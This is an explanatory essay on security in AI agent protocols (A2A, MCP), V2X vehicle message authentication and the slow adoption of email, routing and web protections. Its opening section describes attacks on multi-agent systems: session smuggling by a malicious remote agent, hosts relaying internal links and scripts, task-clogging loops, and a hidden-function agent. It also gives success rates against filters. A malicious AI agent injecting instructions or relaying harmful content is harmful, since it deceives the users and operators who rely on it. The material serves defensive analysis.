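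A malicious remote agent can also slip extra instructions into an open conversation, between the client's request and the final response. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, calls this agent session smuggling. A2A lets a remote agent pause a task to ask for input, so an extra message at this stage doesn't look unusual.

Li and colleagues tested relayed attacks on a working system built from A2A's official samples, with versions for travel, healthcare and finance. In each version, a host agent passed requests to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one attack, a user sent a link to an internal address, and the host forwarded it to a remote agent, which opened it and returned the contents. In another, a remote agent put a script into a document, and the host forwarded the document to the user. The other two attacks were meant to clog the system, one by leaving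 many tasks waiting for input and the other by making agents refer work to one another in a circle. All four attacks succeeded every time, and adding a commercial filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, stopped only some of them.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Link to an internal address, relayed by the host | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script in a document, relayed by the host | 100% | 91–94% |
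| Tasks left waiting for input | 100% | 85–91% |
| Agents referring work in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |

These results come from running software, and the last two support the A2ABreak findings on paused tasks and circular waiting. But the system was a set of samples meant to show how a protocol works, and a commercial product may have more protection. The script test was also lenient because it counted an attack as successful if a document containing a test marker reached the client, whether or not a browser would have run the script.

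The relay tests measured spread across one intermediary, using a link and a script, which a host can forward without being influenced by them. An injected instruction has to influence each model along the way, so it might die out sooner. If each agent independently passed it on 90% of the time, it would survive five hand-offs in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). At 50%, it would survive in about 3%. But a host that sends the same text to three agents gives it three chances to continue.

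In another test, they placed one agent with hidden functions and a harmless-looking card in each version of the system. The system never detected the agent, and scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The fall in scores is the more useful result because it shows that one bad agent can degrade work that depends on several.

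A2A does not seem to be the main cause of the relay problem. Li and colleagues rebuilt three of the attacks in LangGraph, a code library for building groups of agents, which has no open discovery. All three again succeeded every time. A host that forwards text, links and documents without checking them will do so under any protocol. Open discovery does affect which agents can take part. The developer of a LangGraph system normally chooses them all, whereas an A2A host may pick one from a card that a stranger published.

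### Where MCP and A2A meet

Many systems use both protocols. Lotfi and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which a company's main agent uses MCP to query internal databases, then uses A2A to delegate parts of the work to agents at other organisations. One model therefore handles both private data and outside text, and can also send messages out. Willison blamed this combination for the GitHub leak.

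MCP and A2A start from different ideas of trust. Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP servers as subordinate tools under the application's full control, and A2A agents as independent peers. This contrast is useful but too simple, because another company often runs the MCP server, and the application can't see inside it any more than inside a remote agent. The protocols differ more in what they lead users to expect. A tool should do one thing when called, while an agent may ask questions, delegate work to other agents and take a week to finish.

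A gateway can blur this difference by presenting an A2A agent to an MCP application as a tool. Suppose the gardening club's assistant supports only MCP and reaches the Welsh translator through such a gateway. The gateway would probably build the tool's description from the agent card, so text that a stranger wrote for A2A would reach the assistant through MCP. If the editor approved a tool called "translate" after seeing its inputs, that approval would cover an agent that can pass the newsletter on to agents the editor has never heard of.

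The gateway can also lose the editor's identity while complying with both MCP and A2A. MCP forbids the gateway from forwarding the token it received from the assistant, and A2A requires only that the gateway identify itself to the translator. Unless the gateway's developer adds another way to pass on the editor's identity, the translator receives a request that identifies only the gateway and cannot apply the editor's own permissions.

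There is much less evidence on combinations of MCP and A2A than on either protocol alone. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compare MCP, A2A and two smaller standards. They include the risks of combining protocols, but they derive these risks from the designs and present them as hypotheses. Their experiment covers several MCP servers used together, where a call can reach the wrong provider. Lotfi and colleagues leave the combination of MCP and A2A to future work, and Syed's idea of pivoting from one protocol to another has no measured success rate yet.

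The individual steps are better established. Tests on running software have shown models following instructions in tool descriptions and hosts relaying harmful material between agents, and a gateway can connect the two. The gateway can also be a good place for checks, because all traffic between the protocols passes through it. A company could have its gateway accept cards only from known publishers and attach the user's identity to each request, without waiting for either standard to change. Those checks would cover only connections through that gateway, and the remote agents would still have to be able to interpret the attached identity.

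## Vehicle messages: what signatures prevent and what they do not

A2A makes signatures optional and leaves clients to decide which keys to trust. In V2X, every car signs its safety messages, and receivers know in advance which authorities issue valid certificates, so V2X shows how much spoofing is still possible when authentication is required. The older network inside the car has no authentication.

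### From the CAN bus to the 2015 Jeep recall

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the engine, brakes, locks and radio. Many of them communicate over a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared wire on which any connected computer can send and receive messages. A CAN message has a number for its type but nothing that proves which computer sent it. If a braking command appears on the wire, the brake computer can't determine whether it came from the right controller or from the CD player. This design was tolerable when an attacker had to get into the car to reach the wire.

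In 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues plugged into a car's internal network and showed that they could engage individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could cut the brake lines. In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues answered them in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* by taking control of a mass-produced car without touching it. They got in through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the media player, Bluetooth and the built-in cellular modem. Each route depended on a separate software bug, but because the car's systems shared an internal network, a bug in the entertainment system could give an attacker control of the whole car. Manufacturers couldn't remove every route, because US law requires the diagnostic port.

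In July 2015, two security researchers demonstrated remote control of a Jeep. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2015). NHTSA received the researchers' report on 20 July, and by 22 July the cellular provider had closed the open port that allowed long-range access. Fiat Chrysler also posted owners a USB drive with a software update, which took much longer to reach every car. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), about 75% of the vehicles had been repaired by the April 2016 report and 98.6% by the July 2017 report. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries when it opened its inquiry.

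### One message from sending to braking

The designers of V2X, unlike those of CAN, expected messages from unknown senders. Suppose a van brakes hard, and the driver of a car further back can't see it past a lorry. The van's V2X unit puts together a basic safety message containing the time and the van's position, speed, heading and brake status. The American standards require ten of these messages a second (Medam, 2026, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*). European cars send a similar message at most ten times a second, and a separate type of message for hazards and accidents.

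The van then signs the message under IEEE 1609.2, the American security standard. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the message and its current certificate together, then signs the hash with the private key that matches the certificate. Including the certificate in the hash stops another car from claiming the van's message by attaching its own certificate. The van broadcasts the message and signature, attaching the certificate to every message or only to some.

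The red car checks that the certificate leads back to a root authority it trusts, is in date and is not on the revocation list. It then verifies the signature on the message. If all the checks pass, the safety software compares the van's movement with the red car's course to work out whether a collision is likely. It may warn the driver or, in an automated car, apply the brakes.

A false message can do more harm if it makes a car brake than if it only warns the driver. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, assumed that V2X would only warn drivers. On that assumption, their risk assessment found that attacks on the credential system would not make collisions more likely than without V2X. Their main worry was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. Medam considers cars that brake automatically,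 where a false alert can have a physical effect before anyone has judged it.

Checking signatures is a substantial load for a car's computer. If 100 vehicles are in range and each sends ten messages a second, the car receives 1,000 messages a second. A processor verifying them one at a time would have one millisecond for each. Certificates add less work because the car can store those it has already checked. If all 100 neighbours change certificates every five minutes, a new one appears about every three seconds, and vehicles coming into range add more.

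Medam proposes a limit of ten milliseconds for deciding whether to accept a message. At 1,000 messages a second, about ten more arrive during that time, so the car would have to work on several at once.

These checks prevent a good deal of spoofing. A person with a radio but no certificate can't produce a message that receivers will accept, and nobody can alter the van's message without breaking the signature. Receivers can also use the time in the message to reject recordings of old messages. Cars from different makers can still communicate without any earlier contact. Unlike an open agent directory, V2X has authorities that decide which devices may join.

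### How a car gets its certificates

Ordinary certificates would authenticate vehicle messages but expose drivers to tracking. If a car signed its position ten times a second under the same identity, anyone with enough receivers could follow it to the driver's home. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which Brecht and colleagues designed with support from the US Department of Transportation, therefore lets a car prove that it is enrolled without showing which car it is.

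*Enrolment* takes place in a secure setting at the start of a V2X unit's life, and only certified types of device are eligible. The unit receives the certificates of the authorities it should trust, along with an enrolment certificate that works like a passport. With its enrolment certificate, the unit requests *pseudonym certificates*, which it uses to sign its road messages. Pseudonym certificates contain no name, number plate or other real-world identifier.

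The request passes through several organisations so that no single one can track the car. A proxy hides the car's location from the registration authority, which checks the enrolment certificate. The registration authority then splits the request into requests for single certificates and shuffles them with those of other cars. In the trial version, it shuffled 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first. The pseudonym authority signs each certificate without knowing which car it is for, and encrypts it so that the registration authority can't read it on the way back.

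Every pseudonym certificate needs its own pair of keys, and a car might struggle to generate and upload thousands of them over a poor connection. The SCMS uses a method called butterfly keys to avoid this. The car picks one secret number, a, and sends the public value A = aG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody has a practical way to work back from A to a. The car also supplies a function f, which the registration authority uses to compute a public key for each certificate i:

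Bᵢ = A + f(i)G

The matching private key is a + f(i), which only the car can compute. But the registration authority would recognise Bᵢ if it later saw that key on the road. The pseudonym authority therefore adds a random number cᵢ, which changes the public key to Bᵢ + cᵢG and the private key to a + f(i) + cᵢ. It encrypts cᵢ and sends it to the car. The registration authority knows which car made the request and the pseudonym authority knows the final public keys, so neither can link the two alone.

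### Twenty identities for one car

An earlier American trial gave each certificate its own five-minute period, so a car had only one valid identity at a time. This takes 12 certificates an hour, or 105,120 a year. A car that rarely connected to the SCMS might need three years' supply, more than 300,000 certificates. Since the average American commute took less than an hour a day, over 95% of them would have expired unused. Brecht and colleagues rejected the scheme because storing so many certificates in a car would cost too much.

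They proposed giving each car at least 20 certificates a week, all valid for that week, which comes to at least 1,040 a year, or 3,120 over three years. This fits their estimate that the full system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles, or about 1,000 per vehicle. Another of their calculations assumes an average of 40 a week.

Because of this overlap, one car holds 20 valid identities at once. An attacker who took control of its V2X unit could pose as 20 cars and report a traffic jam on an empty road. Posing as many parties is called a Sybil attack. The signatures would all be valid, and the certificates are designed so that receivers can't tell that they belong to the same car.

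European proposals vary in how many identities they allow. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports weekly pools of 10 to 100 certificates.

| Scheme | Certificates valid at once | Certificates a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute certificates in the American trial | 1 | 105,120 |
| SCOOP@F, a European pilot project | 10 | 520 |
| SCMS design | At least 20 | At least 1,040 |
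| European Commission's certificate policy | 100 | 5,200 |

A small pool limits false identities but makes a car easier to track. Suppose a car drives for an hour a day and changes certificate every five minutes. In a week it uses a certificate 84 times, so with a pool of 20 it has to use each one about four times. A listener who hears the same certificate on Monday and Thursday knows the same car passed twice. With a pool of 100, the car does not have to repeat any.

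*The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) says that a new pseudonym for every message would be best for privacy but could be far too expensive. At ten messages a second, an hour of driving would use 36,000 certificates. The paper also mentions proposals at the other extreme, with one or a few pseudonyms a day.

Part of this exposure comes from the design, because a scheme can let cars change pseudonyms often without having several valid at once. Issue First Activate Later, which the 2022 survey also describes, permits only one valid pseudonym at a time and never reuses it. Another option might be secure hardware that blocks signing under two pseudonyms in the same period. Brecht and colleagues already assume that cars keep their keys in secure hardware, though an attacker who broke into it would get the whole pool.

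### Reporting and revoking a car

The SCMS relies on *misbehaviour detection* to find enrolled cars that send false messages. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position as three metres to the left of where it really is, in the path of oncoming traffic. Cars coming the other way get collision warnings, and their software should detect that something is wrong. These cars save the suspicious messages and send them, encrypted, to a misbehaviour authority.

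As reports accumulate, the authority must determine whether they concern one car or several. It asks the pseudonym authority for the hidden values behind the certificates, then asks one of two linkage authorities whether those values belong to the same device. The linkage authority can answer yes or no without identifying the car. This check can also expose a Sybil attack, but only after other cars have reported the false identities.

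To revoke the car, the misbehaviour authority has to tell every receiver which certificates to reject. A plain list covering a three-year supply of certificates, with an eight-byte identifier for each, would take up about 25 kilobytes for one car and about 250 megabytes for 10,000 cars.

The SCMS shortens the list with values that each certificate contains from the start. Two linkage authorities each hold a secret seed for the car and compute a new seed each week by hashing the last one with their own ID:

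seed for week i = H(authority ID, seed for week i − 1)

The value in each certificate comes from both authorities' seeds for that week. To revoke a car, the misbehaviour authority publishes this week's two seeds. Any receiver can then compute the values in all of the car's current and future certificates. It can't reverse the hash to find earlier values, so the driver's earlier trips stay private. The revocation list needs only one entry per car, and a list of 10,000 entries is about 400 kilobytes.

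The main weakness of revocation is delay. Cars may pick up the revocation list from roadside equipment or from one another, and Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit could supply the Zurich area within a few hours. The authority also needs time to collect reports and investigate, and the suspect car's signatures remain valid in the meantime. Revoking cars too quickly is also risky, because malicious reports might get an honest car removed, and a revoked car has to go through secure enrolment again before it can return.

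In 2018, the detection algorithms were still under development, and the format for misbehaviour reports was not final.

### False content under a valid signature

A signature shows where a message came from, but not whether it is true. Signed agent cards have the same limitation, since they can list skills that nobody has tested. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2025) describes trust scores as a second line of defence against authorised senders who lie, although a sender with a good score can start lying at any time.

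Message content can also be false when nobody is lying. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) simulated cars that combined their own sensor readings with reports from other vehicles. On average, 3.4 connected vehicles reported the same object, which helped cars detect things they would otherwise have missed. But satellite positioning errors alone were enough to produce *ghost vehicles*, which exist only in the receiving car's picture of the road. In one noisy condition, a car detected about four ghosts on average. Ghosts presumably appear when reports of one real vehicle disagree so much that the receiver counts it more than once.

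Researchers often test detectors of false position reports on VeReMi, a public collection of simulated vehicle messages with the false ones marked. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, removed some of the data to imitate lost messages and blocked views. Most earlier detectors don't allow for such gaps. With 20% of the data missing at random, Sedar and Kalalas's detector was 82% accurate on cars that kept reporting one fixed position and 92% accurate on cars that reported random positions. It did much worse when an attacker exploited the gaps. Accuracy combines verdicts on honest and false messages, so these figures don't show how often the detector would flag an honest driver.

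False messages can also affect traffic signals. I-SIG, an American signal control system, uses reports from approaching vehicles to plan its green lights. *A Blockchain-Based Architecture for Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which one spoofed vehicle in the system's arrival table caused congestion. The controller had about five to seven seconds to make a plan and lacked the computing power to validate the data as well. A false message to a signal can delay everyone at the junction, while one sent to a car may affect a few vehicles around it.

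Keeping the signal control algorithm secret is a weak defence because an attacker may not need to know it. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, studied an attacker who had no access to I-SIG's control logic and instead learned an approximate model of it.

*Shared perception* widens the problem because cars report what their sensors detect as well as their own movements. This could let a car see a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, but it also lets a dishonest sender invent or erase other road users. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested such attacks on cars sharing data from LiDAR, a laser-based sensor. More than 86% of the attacks succeeded in simulation. In tests with three real vehicles at a test site, attacks caused hard braking and collisions. Message integrity rules didn't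 prevent the attacks, because the attacker's car changed the data before signing it.

Their defence has each car share a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. A receiver looks for places that one car marks as free and another marks as occupied, then compares the combined map with the objects it has detected. This caught 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate below 3%, but it works only if at least one honest car can see the area in question.

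A false positive rate of 3% may be too high for everyday traffic. Suppose one in 1,000 situations involves an attack. In 100,000 situations, the detector would catch about 92 of the 100 attacks and raise up to 3,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine. The detector might be good enough for collecting evidence over time, but not for revoking a car's credentials after one alarm.

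Smaller falsifications are harder to detect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies attacks that slightly shift the apparent position of a real vehicle instead of inventing one. In simulated driving, shifts towards the victim's lane caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios, and shifts away from it increased the risk of collision in 40%. Existing defences mainly check for large disagreements and detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. A new defence that focuses on the objects most important to the next driving decision detected 58–84%, with a false positive rate of 5%.

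Both studies assume that the attacker fully controls a car and knows the model that processes the shared data. These conditions are hard to meet, but simpler systems may be easier to deceive. Both studies describe falsifying a plain list of detected objects as trivial, and the European standard for shared perception uses roughly that kind of message.

### Seventy-six attacks on simulated traffic

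*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) measured how false messages affected traffic, whereas most studies measure whether a detector flags them. The simulation contained 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers. Another 150 honest vehicles could change speed in response to messages. The researchers wrote 76 attack profiles in nine groups, ran each group separately and then all nine together, and compared these runs with one without attacks.

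| Type of attack | Collisions | Change from the run without attacks | Collisions linked to a false message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – | 0 |
| Position | 74 | +8 | 1 |
| Speed | 105 | +39 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 62 | −4 | 3 |
| Heading | 75 | +9 | 0 |
| Vehicle size | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Replayed or old data | 61 | −5 | 0 |
| Flooding | 65 | −1 | 0 |
| False identities and ghosts | 76 | +10 | 7 |
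| Attacks on specific safety functions | 60 | −6 | 1 |
| All groups together | 66 | 0 | 7 |

Only the result for speed clearly stands out. Each run used the same traffic and random seeds, so nobody knows how much the totals would vary by chance. If collisions were independent, a difference of about ten between two runs would not be unusual, but a difference of 39 would be rare. In one case from the speed group, a stationary car reported travelling at 46 metres a second. The car behind sped up to follow it and hit it about two seconds later.

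Collision totals also don't reflect all of the danger. When all the attacks ran together, the number of collisions stayed at 66, but the number of close encounters, in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, rose from 794 to 859.

In the most interesting result, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and an honest car, A, began to move in response. A's next message correctly described this movement, and another honest car, B, received it and began to move too, about a second after the attacker's false report. B was reacting indirectly to the attacker, but a detector that examined A's message would have found nothing wrong, because the signature could be valid and the content was true.

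Gaber and colleagues ran the simulation with message security switched off, so it did not test how well signatures work. With signatures on, the chain from the attacker to A and B would probably still work if the attacker had a valid certificate, because each car would sign under its own identity. Attacks with invented identities would be harder, because the attacker would need a certificate for each identity and could use only as many identities as the certificate pool allowed.

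The collision results probably exaggerate the danger to real cars. A fifth of the vehicles were attackers, a very high share. The team also disabled the simulator's usual check for a safe following distance whenever a car was obeying a command based on a message. A real car with working radar should detect that the vehicle ahead isn't moving, whatever that vehicle reports.

### Checking messages against a car's own sensors

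A car can check messages against its radar, cameras and LiDAR, whose readings a remote sender's messages can't easily change. If a message reports a vehicle directly ahead on a clear road and the car's sensors detect nothing there, the message is probably false. An AI agent usually has no such independent evidence when it reads an agent card or a web page.

Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025) use these checks in *CATS* to build a record of each sender. They first staged an attack in which a false report of a car running a red light could make another car stop at a junction. In their system, a car votes for a sender if its own sensors confirm the report, votes against the sender if they contradict it, and doesn't vote if it can't see the place in question. A central authority collects the votes and tells cars whose messages to ignore. Limits on how often a car can vote make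 it harder for a few attackers to discredit an honest driver.

In simulations of two cities, CATS reduced the number of bad messages by a factor of 230 on average compared with other approaches, but it blocked good messages about 4.2 times as often. That seems tolerable if the other system blocks one good message in 1,000, because CATS would block about four. If the other system blocks one in 20, CATS would block about one in five.

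Sensor checks work least well where V2X is most useful. The driver in the red car needs the van's warning because a lorry blocks the view, but it blocks the car's cameras too, so the car cannot confirm the warning. Accepting only messages the car could confirm would remove most of the danger from false warnings, but the car would also discard the van's warning. The remaining options are to look for matching reports from other sources, rely on the sender's past record or accept some risk.

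The cost of ignoring a real warning can justify acting on a doubtful one. Let p be the chance that a warning is false, F the cost of braking needlessly and M the cost of ignoring a real emergency. Braking has the lower expected cost when:

(1 − p) × M > p × F, or p < M ÷ (M + F)

If ignoring a real emergency is 20 times as harmful as needless braking, the car should brake unless it is more than about 95% sure that the warning is false. An attacker can exploit this caution, because a false warning only has to be slightly believable. Needless braking can also cause a rear-end collision, so the harm it does is not small in heavy traffic. A milder response, such as easing off the accelerator, may often be better than full braking or ignoring the message.

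Under Medam's proposal, a car can accept a message, drop it, quarantine it or, if the warning is doubtful, pass it to a roadside unit, which compares reports from several vehicles. The car's own decision takes up to 10 milliseconds and the roadside unit's up to 50. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 1.8 metres in those 60 milliseconds, so the delay adds little risk compared with a wrong decision. But Medam has not tested the design, and it can't work on roads without roadside equipment.

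### Deployment in 2026

In January 2017, the US Department of Transportation proposed requiring V2X in new light vehicles, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Europe has no general requirement either. The standards are still developing, and Gaber and colleagues cite a May 2026 version of the European specification for position messages.

Manufacturers are also split between two kinds of radio. Medam reports that DSRC, which is related to Wi-Fi, still competes with cellular V2X in current deployments, although the American communications regulator decided in 2024 to phase out DSRC. Both carry the same standard messages and are open to the same false content. But a car with only one of these radios can't receive messages from a car with only the other, so the split reduces the benefit of V2X without removing the need to defend against false messages.

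Low uptake reduces the benefits of V2X more than it reduces the exposure of equipped cars to attack. If one car in ten has a compatible radio, two cars that meet at random have a 1 in 100 chance of being able to exchange messages, but an attacker with one valid V2X unit can reach one in ten of the cars nearby. At 50% uptake, the two cars would have a 1 in 4 chance, and the attacker could reach half the cars nearby. Roadside units increase the benefit relative to the exposure because an equipped car can use their warnings even when no other car has a radio.

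Most of the evidence on V2X attacks therefore comes from simulations and small trials, and the rate of attacks on ordinary roads is unknown. The Jeep demonstration used the car's cellular connection, not V2X. As more automated cars act on V2X messages without waiting for a driver, the assumption that a false message causes only a false warning will hold for fewer cars.

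## Optional security and slow upgrades in older internet protocols

V2X standards included digital signatures before most cars had V2X radios. Email, internet routing and the web got their protections after millions of machines depended on the unprotected versions, and the upgrades took decades. MCP and A2A are much younger, but many of their protections are optional, as those upgrades were at first.

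### Email: anyone could name any sender

SMTP, the standard for sending email, dates from 1982, when the network had a few hundred machines and their operators largely trusted one another. The receiving machine accepts the sender address supplied by the sending machine without checking it. Spammers and fraudsters exploited this heavily from the 1990s on.

Suppose a bakery wants to stop strangers sending invoices in its name. An email has two sender addresses: the envelope address, which mail servers exchange, and the "From" address, which the reader sees. SPF, published in 2006, covers the envelope address. The bakery lists the servers that may send its mail in the domain name system, the internet's public directory, and the receiving server checks that list. A fraudster can get round this by using their own domain in the envelope address and the bakery's in the "From" address. SPF also fails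 when a customer forwards mail from an old account to a new one, because the forwarding server isn't on the bakery's list.

DKIM followed in 2007. The bakery's mail server signs each message, and the receiver gets the public key from the bakery's entry in the directory. The signature stays valid if the message is forwarded unchanged. However, the signature can come from any domain, so a fraudster can use their own domain to validly sign a message that shows the bakery's address.

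DMARC, which a group of large mail companies and senders released in 2012, connects the SPF and DKIM checks to the sender address the reader sees. A message passes only if the domain in the "From" line matches one that has passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to deliver failing messages as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

In April 2014, Yahoo told receivers to reject mail that failed DMARC checks. This disrupted mailing lists across the internet, because a list resends members' messages from its own machine and often adds a footer that breaks the signature. Many domain owners therefore used their DMARC policies to ask receivers to take no action on failing mail.

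Use of email authentication rose faster once large receivers required it. In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began to require SPF, DKIM and at least a minimal DMARC policy from bulk senders, which Gmail defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail. In a 2025 survey of 1.8 million leading email domains, the security company EasyDMARC found that 47.7% had a DMARC policy, up from 27.2% in 2023. Fewer than 8% had a policy that instructs receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC checks.

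### Routing: neighbours believed one another

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, each network announces the blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. The original protocol had no way to check whether a network had any right to the addresses it announced.

In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. Its upstream provider passed the announcement to the rest of the world. Routers prefer announcements for smaller address blocks, and Pakistan Telecom's block was smaller than YouTube's, so much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours. In 2018, thieves used the same weakness to divert traffic meant for Amazon's domain name service and stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

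The main fix is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the regional address registries began to offer widely in 2011. A registry knows who holds each block of addresses, so it can issue the holder a certificate. The holder then signs a record stating which network may announce the block and the smallest part of it that the network may announce separately. Routers elsewhere compare each announcement with these records. They can discard announcements that contradict a record, but they have to accept those with no record, because discarding them would cut off a large part of the internet.

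Doug Madory of Kentik and Job Snijders of Fastly reported that RPKI records covered more than half of IPv4 routes by May 2024. An announcement that contradicted a record spread only a third to a half as far as it otherwise would have. But RPKI checks only the network listed as a route's origin, so a hijacker can claim to be one step away from the rightful network and the announcement still passes. BGPsec, a 2017 standard in which every network along the route adds a signature, would prevent this, but almost nobody uses it.

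### Why the first adopters gain little

RPKI protects a route only if the address holder has published a record and the network receiving the route checks it, so the benefit of doing either depends on others doing the other. If a share p of holders publish records and a share q of networks check them, independently of each other, the share of cases protected is p × q. This is 1% when both shares are 10%, and 25% when both are 50%.

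BGPsec is less likely to protect a route because every network on the route must take part. If a share p of all networks has adopted it, the share of four-network routes it protects is p⁴, which is about 6% at 50% adoption and 66% at 90%. An early adopter would pay for new equipment and see almost no benefit for years.

These calculations assume that adopters are scattered at random. In practice, a large carrier that discards false routes also protects many smaller networks behind it, so adoption by a few large carriers can raise the benefit for everyone else. A large provider similarly changed the incentives in email. A small company that rejected unauthenticated mail in 2010 would mainly have lost real mail, so senders had little reason to authenticate. Gmail could require authentication from bulk senders in 2024 because they would rather fix their settings than lose access to Gmail users.

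### Web encryption and downgrade attacks

The web began in 1991 without encryption, on the assumption that no one on the networks carrying a page would read or alter it. Online shopping made that assumption unsafe, and in 1995 the browser company Netscape published SSL 2.0, the first public version of its encryption protocol. SSL 3.0 followed in 1996, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took over the protocol and renamed it TLS in 1999. For years, many sites encrypted only their login and payment pages. In 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep exploited this gap to let people on open Wi-Fi networks take over the accounts of other users who had already logged in.

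Support for old versions also made *downgrade attacks* possible. When a browser connects to a server, it offers the versions and encryption methods it supports, and the server picks from them. An attacker can interfere with this choice so that an up-to-date browser and server use an old, weak option. This works only if both still accept that option.

Many servers dropped the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number, although they should have proposed an older one. To keep those sites working, browser makers had the browser try again with an older version. An attacker on the network could then block the first attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. In 2014, Google researchers showed that such an attacker could recover login cookies, using an attack called POODLE. SSL 3.0 was 18 years old by then, and hardly any sites still needed it.

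Deliberately weak encryption also long outlasted its purpose. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad, so SSL included weak "export" options. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that 8.4% of the top million web domains still accepted one of these options, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use it, in an attack they named Logjam.

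### What TLS 1.3 removed

Earlier versions of TLS mostly added better methods and left the old ones available. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018 after four years of work, removed the old ones. Earlier versions had accumulated more than 300 combinations of methods, while TLS 1.3 started with five. It dropped the export options that Logjam exploited, along with several other methods that researchers had broken.

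The short list also made connections faster. Under TLS 1.2, the browser had to wait for the server to pick a method before sending its part of the key. With few methods left, the browser can guess the server's choice and send its part in the first message, which saves a round trip. TLS 1.3 also has the server sign the whole negotiation, so an attacker can't alter the list of methods unnoticed. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 uses an older version for a connection, it puts a fixed marker in its reply, and a modern browser that finds the marker ends the connection.

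Some banks relied on an old form of key exchange to inspect their own traffic. In 2016 they asked the IETF to keep it in TLS 1.3, but the IETF refused. Some firewalls also delayed the upgrade by dropping connections in a format they didn't recognise, so the designers eventually made TLS 1.3 connections look like resumed TLS 1.2 connections.

Much of the pressure to upgrade came from browser makers. In 2017, Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they had password or card fields, and in 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Also in 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. The IETF did not formally retire either version until 2021. Lower costs also encouraged upgrades, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt had offered free certificates since late 2015.

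Google wrote in October 2025 that the share of Chrome page visits using encrypted connections rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. In mid-2025, Qualys's SSL Pulse survey of about 150,000 popular sites found that three-quarters supported TLS 1.3. About a quarter still accepted TLS 1.0, which does little harm to people whose browsers refuse it.

| System | Unprotected version | Main repair | First sign of broad use | Years from start to broad use |
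|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email senders | 1982 | DMARC, 2012 | Gmail and Yahoo require it of bulk senders, 2024 | 42 |
| Routing | 1989 | RPKI, 2011 | Records cover half of IPv4 routes, 2024 | 35 |
| Web pages | 1991 | SSL, 1995 | Half of Firefox page loads encrypted, 2017 | 26 |

The web upgraded its security fastest, probably because an encrypted site protects its own visitors immediately, whatever other sites do. A few browser makers could also pressure sites that lagged behind, whereas BGP has no equivalent of a browser.

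### "Be liberal in what you accept"

When the browser retries with an older version, it follows the *robustness principle*, a rule that many internet engineers learned early. Jon Postel, who edited several of the founding standards, wrote in 1980 that programs should be conservative in what they do and liberal in what they accept from others.

Accepting messages with small mistakes made sense at the time. The early standards were short and sometimes ambiguous, and programmers in different places read them differently. If programs had rejected every faulty message, few machines could have communicated. The web benefited too, because browsers displayed pages with missing or misplaced tags, so amateurs could publish without mastering the rules.

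Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue against the principle in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published in 2023. When a receiver quietly accepts a faulty message, the sender's developer never finds out about the fault. Other programs copy it, and new receivers then have to accept it too in order to work with existing senders. Eventually, a newcomer who follows only the written standard can't build a working program. The accumulated exceptions also make programs harder to analyse for security.

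Thomson and Schinazi want maintainers to keep a standard up to date and receivers to report faults instead of working around them. Receivers don't have to reject everything new, because a protocol can require them to consistently ignore extensions they don't know. Chrome's developers used a technique called GREASE to keep servers able to do this. The browser includes meaningless reserved values in its TLS messages, so a server that wrongly rejects unfamiliar values fails immediately, while its developer can still fix it.

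Strictness has the same first-adopter problem as RPKI. If one browser refuses a faulty page that others display, users will blame the browser. Standards bodies can avoid some of this by specifying exactly how to handle faulty input, as the HTML5 specification does for web pages. Every browser can then tolerate the same errors in the same way.

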